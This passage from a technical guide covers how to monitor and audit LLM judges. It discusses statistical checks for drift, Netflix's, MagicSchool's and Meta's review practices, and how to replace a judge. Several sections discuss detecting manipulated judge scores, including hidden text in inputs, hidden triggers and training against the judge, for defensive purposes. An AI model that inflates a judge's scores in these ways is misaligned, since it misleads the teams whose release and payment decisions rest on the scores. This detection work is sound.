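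Suppose the team labels 100 outputs that scored 5 and 100 that scored lower, and finds 17 manipulated outputs in the top group and none in the other. Pooling the samples gives 17 out of 200, or 8.5%, but weighting each group by its share of all outputs gives 0.0595 × 17% + 0.9405 × 0%, or 1.0%. The rate in the lower group is still uncertain, because a sample of 100 could contain no manipulated outputs even if 3% of that group, about 280 outputs, were manipulated. The same weighting works when outputs are grouped by source, such as suppliers whose scores rose and all others.

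*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends fewer human reviews in groups where the judge predicts human ratings well. This saves the most reviews when the judge's accuracy varies a lot between groups. After an alarm, however, a team that relies on old accuracy figures could miss manipulated scores, because an attacker may have targeted a group in which the judge used to be reliable.

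A judge gives some top scores by mistake even without an attack, so the team also needs human labels for top-scoring outputs from before the alarm. If people reject 5% of the earlier 5s, adding the 100 manipulated outputs raises the rejected share of 5s to about 21%. With 100 labels from each period, this difference is about 3.5 standard errors. Random samples of the same size from all outputs would almost certainly not reveal it.

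The labellers shouldn't know the judge's score or where an output came from. For example, in the audit in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), experts checked 15 items from each of nine models for each type of score, on sheets that hid the model and the judge's verdict. The sample was deliberately balanced across the judge's score levels, so its unweighted agreement rate doesn't measure how often the judge agrees with experts on ordinary output.

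### An order of checks after scores rise

Anchors come first because re-scoring them is cheap, and because a changed judge would distort the later comparisons. Next, the team can remove the effect of a new input mix by combining each group's new average with its old share:

adjusted mean = Σ_g (old share of g) × (new average of g)

In the first section's example, where the mean rose from 3.5 to 3.7, the adjusted mean returns to 3.5 if the new mix caused the rise but stays at 3.7 if manipulation did.

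The team can then split the remaining rise by source, such as user, supplier or model version. With many sources, a few will appear to have changed by chance, so the team should check whether any suspicious rise also appears in newer outputs. The team can use these results to decide which outputs to regrade and where to use human labels.

| Check | Result | What it rules out | What is still possible |
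|---|---|---|---|
| Re-score the anchors | Higher | An unchanged judge | Other causes at the same time |
| | Unchanged | A judge that is more lenient on everything | A change on other kinds of items, or a hidden trigger |
| Restore the old input mix | The rise disappears | An overall rise within groups | Opposite changes that cancel |
| | The rise remains | A new mix of known groups as the full cause | Easier requests within a group |
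| Split by source | A few sources rose | A change that affects all sources equally | Manipulation, easier requests or real improvement in those sources |
| | All sources rose | A single source as the cause | A new release, a widely copied trick or training against the judge |
| Regrade | Falls more than on trusted outputs | Better quality as the full cause | Deliberate or accidental inflation |
| | Falls no more than on trusted outputs | A large effect from the text or shortcut tested | Other shortcuts, or errors that both gradings share |
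| Label a sample | Quality rose as much as the scores | Overall inflation | A better product or easier requests |
| | Quality rose less | Real improvement as the full cause | Manipulation, or harmless changes in the judge's errors |

Human labelling is the slowest check, so if the scores decide a release or a payment, the team should draw a random sample for labelling as soon as the monitor triggers an alert. The team should also save the original files, because cleaning them removes the hidden text that would prove an attack.

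## How do organisations monitor the judges they have deployed?

Netflix, Meta and MagicSchool (which makes AI tools for schools) have each published an account of how they check their LLM judges. At all three, people review some of the judged outputs. None of the accounts reports how often these checks would catch a judge that had drifted.

### Netflix compares its judge with human raters

At least three people label each explanation in Netflix's weekly sample of about 300. As Kong and colleagues describe, the sample covers explanations that the judge passed at once, passed after revision and rejected, in a mix that stays the same from week to week. The majority label counts as correct. Netflix then scores the judge and each rater against it, for example on the share of bad explanations they fail. It raises an alert if

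judge's score < (raters' average score) − 2 × (standard deviation of the raters' scores)

Suppose three raters catch 94%, 93% and 92% of the bad explanations. Their average is 93% and their standard deviation is 1 point, so the alert limit is 91%. In a week with harder explanations, they might catch 90%, 85% and 80%. The average falls to 85%, the standard deviation rises to 5 points, and the limit drops to 75%. A fixed limit of 91% would have raised an alert about a judge that did as well as the raters that week.

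But disagreement can also grow because a rater is careless. If the third rater catches only 80% in the easy week, the limit falls from 91% to 73%, and a judge could become much worse without anyone noticing.

A standard deviation calculated from three values is also unstable. If the true standard deviation is 3 points and the raters' scores follow a normal distribution, the estimate will fall between 0.5 and 5.8 points in 95% of weeks, which puts the limit between 1 and 12 points below the average rater. A judge as good as a typical rater would fall below the limit in 11% of checks, compared with 2.3% if Netflix knew the true average and standard deviation. Pooling the raters' variance over ten weeks would bring the estimate within about 30% of the true standard deviation, but the limit would then adapt less to a single hard week.

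The rule also slightly favours the raters over the judge, because each rater helps decide the majority label. If three raters each make independent errors on 10% of items, each disagrees with the majority on 9%, while a judge with the same error rate disagrees with it on 12%. Comparing each rater with the majority of the others would remove this advantage, but it requires at least four raters.

The judge never fell below the limit during the five-week online test, overall or on new titles. An alert would have led Netflix to retune the judge's rubric on the enlarged benchmark, have a person review the result, and keep the old rubric in case it had to switch back. Because no alert occurred, Netflix has tested this response only offline. The lack of alerts doesn't show that the rule works, since there may have been no drift to detect.

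Through the weekly labels, reviewers also found recurring faults that barely affected the agreement scores, such as comparisons between stand-up specials that shared tags but came from very different cultures. Other explanations met every criterion but were still confusing.

Kong and colleagues also treat a lasting fall in the pass rate of first drafts as a sign that the generator has worsened. A stricter judge would lower that rate too, so a team should re-score some stored drafts before attributing the fall to the generator.

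### MagicSchool removes false flags

MagicSchool's 21 judges each look for one fault, such as a false claim or excessive praise, and its analysts review the responses the judges flag. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) report in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* that most of these flags were false. They had a second LLM recheck 140,000 flagged failures from six months of evaluations, and it confirmed 6% of them. On a benchmark of 2,482 synthetic cases, 24 of 4,002 flags (0.6%) were correct.

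The team made three kinds of change:

- Most judges now assess a response up to five times, and flag it only if every run fails it.
- Each judge uses the model that worked best for its task.
- Many rubrics now tell the judge to pass unclear cases or isolated slips.

The new judges raised 88 flags on the same benchmark, and 43 of them (49%) were correct. The number of correct flags probably increased because the team also made some rubrics stricter about priority faults.

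The improvement is large, but its exact size is uncertain. The team tuned the judges on the same benchmark it used to measure them, so they may do worse on new cases. People checked all 88 later flags by hand, while the earlier audit used fixed rules to dismiss some groups of flags. The team also didn't test each change separately, though its records suggest that the rubric changes mattered most overall. For three of the judges, running each one three times instead of once cut flags by about 40%.

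Softer rubrics could also make judges miss real faults. To check this, the team wrote 570 obvious failures, and the new judges caught all of them. Some judges were tested on only 12 of these, so their true detection rate for obvious failures could be as low as 73.5%. Nobody labelled the unflagged benchmark cases, so the number of less obvious failures that the judges miss is unknown.

### Charting a judge that almost never flags anything

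After the changes, the median judge flagged 0.04% of the benchmark, or one case in 2,482. The rate on live traffic may differ, because the benchmark consists of synthetic edge cases. At 0.04%, a judge that scores 1,000 items a day would flag nothing on about two days in three. An ordinary control chart of these daily counts would have a lower limit below zero, so it could never show that the judge had stopped working.

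A chart for rare events plots the number of items between flags instead, which here averages 2,500. If each item has a probability p of being flagged, the chance of no flags in n items is

(1 − p)^n

If a working judge flags each item with probability p = 0.0004, the chance that it flags none falls to 1% after about 11,500 items. A team that used a 1% limit would take 12 days to notice that a judge had stopped flagging anything.

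Rises in the flag rate also take a long time to detect. An e-process designed to catch a doubling of the rate would double the bettor's wealth at each flag and reduce it by 0.04% at every other item. If the rate did double, the wealth would reach 20 after about 20,000 items, or nearly three weeks.

Re-running the obvious failures is much faster. If a judge starts to miss a fifth of them, even a set of 12 has a 93% chance of revealing at least one miss. The check is especially useful for the eight judges that flagged nothing in the benchmark, because a team can't estimate their normal gap between flags.

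Repeated runs can also exaggerate judge drift. Suppose a judge fails a borderline response with probability 0.9 on each run. If the runs are independent, the judge fails it on all five runs 59% of the time (0.9^5). If the judge becomes slightly more lenient and the probability drops to 0.8, that figure falls to 33%. Charting the verdict from the first run avoids this effect and gives the team more failures to count.

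MagicSchool also saw the pass rate from its factual-accuracy judge fall from 97% to 11% in one day, after a provider upgraded the model behind it. The drop would have been obvious on any chart, but the team still had to spend time confirming that the responses had not become worse. Re-scoring even five responses that had passed the day before would probably have shown that the judge had changed, because the upgraded judge would have failed most of them.

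### Meta audits its raters and its judges

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* describes how Meta evaluates AI agents that talk to businesses' customers. Auditors check both the judges and the human reviewers using the "net detection rate", which is the share of real cases detected minus the share of non-cases wrongly flagged. This is the same as Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which Fiedler's two checks also use. A value of 0 means that detection is no better than chance.

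A group of judges had been in use for more than a year before an audit first measured its net detection rate. For failures caused by the agent, the rate was −0.022, although the measures for individual judges had looked acceptable. Later audits gave 0.22, 0.33 and 0.55. For failures caused by information missing from a business's records, the rate rose from 0.30 to 0.69.

The audits also exposed problems with the reviewers. Meta hides items with known labels in the reviewers' normal work and tests the reviewers every two weeks. These checks have led it to reassign reviewers more than 70 times. After one investigation, reviewers caught 81% of missing-information failures, up from 24%.

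These records have no comparison group, so they can't show which measures helped. Over four and a half months, the judges and the reviewers both improved, then levelled off for ten weeks. After that, the audit found no disagreements with the reviewers' labels. The paper treats the reviewers' accuracy from then on as unmeasurable rather than perfect, because an audit that never finds an error gives no information about how many there are.

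### How joint recalibration can hide drift

Meta's reviewers and judges use the same definitions, and Meta regularly renews the reference labels used to test them. Renewing the labels keeps them relevant, but because the definitions are shared, a mistaken change to them affects all reviewers and judges at once.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 conversations fail, and in 50 of those the agent's only fault is asking for information the customer had already given. Under new guidelines, this no longer counts as a failure. Reviewers, auditors and judges all comply, so the measured failure rate on the chart falls from 20% to 15% even though the agent has not changed. The judges still agree with the people, and their net detection rate against the renewed labels stays high. The problem is visible only against the original labels, where the judges now catch 150 of the 200 failures.

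Netflix has the same weakness, because it bases its judges' rubrics on its raters' guidelines. A team can measure the effect of new guidelines by having people label the same sample under both versions. Meta also keeps a separate, static set of expert-labelled conversations for testing new judges. That set can reveal a shared drift as long as Meta keeps the original labels when experts revise them.

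### Google's advice on auditing

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarises advice on auditing LLM judges that Google published in October 2026. Google recommends scoring the same outputs several times, comparing the judge with human experts, and using more than one judge.

According to Google, large differences between repeated scores suggest that the rubric is ambiguous. The hosting service can also cause them. *Smoothing Out LLM Variance for Reliable Enterprise Evals* (Siegel, 2025) reports that results of identical tests at Scale AI changed by up to 15% from one day to the next, and attributes this to how providers batch requests. Repeating the test on several days would capture this variation.

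To compare judges with experts, Google recommends measures that correct for chance agreement, as Cohen's κ does. Norman and colleagues found large gaps between raw agreement and κ, which supports this advice. Google Cloud also tells developers, in *Evaluate a judge model*, to check judges against human ratings.

Google's third recommendation is to use a separate judge for each criterion and to run at least two models on the same output. Google suggests that comparing the models can reveal a deteriorating judge without immediate human review. This works if only one model changes, but models often share errors. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

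Apollo Research (2026) found that averaging several models consistently beat running one model several times, though Anthropic's models gave very similar judgments. MagicSchool considered mixing models but decided that the small gain it could measure didn't justify the extra complexity. Adding human labels may help more than adding judges. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a correction based on five labelled datasets cut the largest error to 1.2%, half that of the best combination of 14 models.

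### Replacing a judge

A planned replacement starts with pinning, or requesting a specific model version instead of a general name that the provider can redirect. Defaults can also change: Google Cloud once named Gemini 1.5 Pro as the default judge in its evaluation service, but its *Gen AI evaluation service API* page names Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team should also store the model version, prompt and settings with every score. Pinning only postpones the change, because providers eventually retire old versions.

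The team then runs the old and new judges on the same live items, while the old one continues to make the decisions. For a pass/fail judge, the standard error of the difference between their pass rates is at most

√(d/n)

where d is the share of items on which the judges disagree and n is the number of items. If they disagree on 8% of 5,000 items, the team knows the difference to within about 0.8 percentage points.

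A different pass rate doesn't show which judge is better. When two pass/fail judges agree, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in accuracy comes from the items on which they disagree:

accuracy of new judge − accuracy of old judge = d × (2r − 1)

Here r is the share of disagreements in which the new judge is right. Suppose people label 100 of the 400 disagreements and side with the new judge in 65. The new judge is then more accurate by 0.08 × (0.65 − 0.35) = 2.4 points, give or take 1.5. A random sample of items would need about 1,400 labels for the same precision. The team still needs a random sample to calibrate the new judge, because the disagreements don't reveal errors that both judges make.

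When a team switches to a new judge, it often can't convert the old scores with a formula. If it has stored the outputs, it can re-score them with the new judge. Otherwise, it should mark a break in the chart and avoid comparing scores across it. In either case, the team should keep the old scores, because past release decisions were based on them.

Finally, the new judge needs its own baseline. The team has to recalculate the chart's mean and limits, re-score the anchors, reset any pass marks and re-estimate the judge's error rates. It can use scores from the parallel run to set the new chart limits if that period was free of manipulation. Changing the product during the same week would make the baseline harder to interpret.

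### What these practices cost, and how well tested they are

Extra judge calls are usually cheap. In Soumik's *Judging the Judges*, a judgment cost about $0.001 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 with Claude Sonnet 4. At these prices, for a product with 10,000 judged items a week, a four-week parallel run would cost $40 to $600, and re-scoring a full year would cost $520 to $7,800. Re-scoring 500 random items from each week of that year would cost $26 to $390, and would show each week's shift to within about 2.5 points if the judges disagree on 8% of items.

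People cost more. Netflix's weekly sample requires at least 900 labels, so even at an assumed $1 per label, four weeks would cost $3,600.

| Practice | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compare judge versions on fixed items | Tested on real version changes by Sunkavalli and by Zhang and Yang | Tens to hundreds of judge calls |
| Correct agreement for chance | Tested on 21 judges by Norman and colleagues | None beyond the human labels |
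| Combine different models | Apollo Research found a benefit, but shared errors limit it | One call per model |
| Require several failed runs, and soften rubrics | MagicSchool's before-and-after comparison, on the cases used for tuning | About one call for most items that pass, and up to five for a flagged one |
| Audit reviewers and judges together | Meta's records, without a comparison group | Auditors, and a second review of each disagreement |
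| Set the alert limit from raters' disagreement | Five weeks at Netflix without an alert | At least 900 labels a week |
| Pin the judge's version | Advice, supported by incidents such as MagicSchool's | Little until the provider retires the version |
| Run both judges on live items, re-score or mark a break, and set a new baseline | Advice based on statistical reasoning | $0.001 to $0.015 per extra judgment, plus labels for disagreements and calibration |
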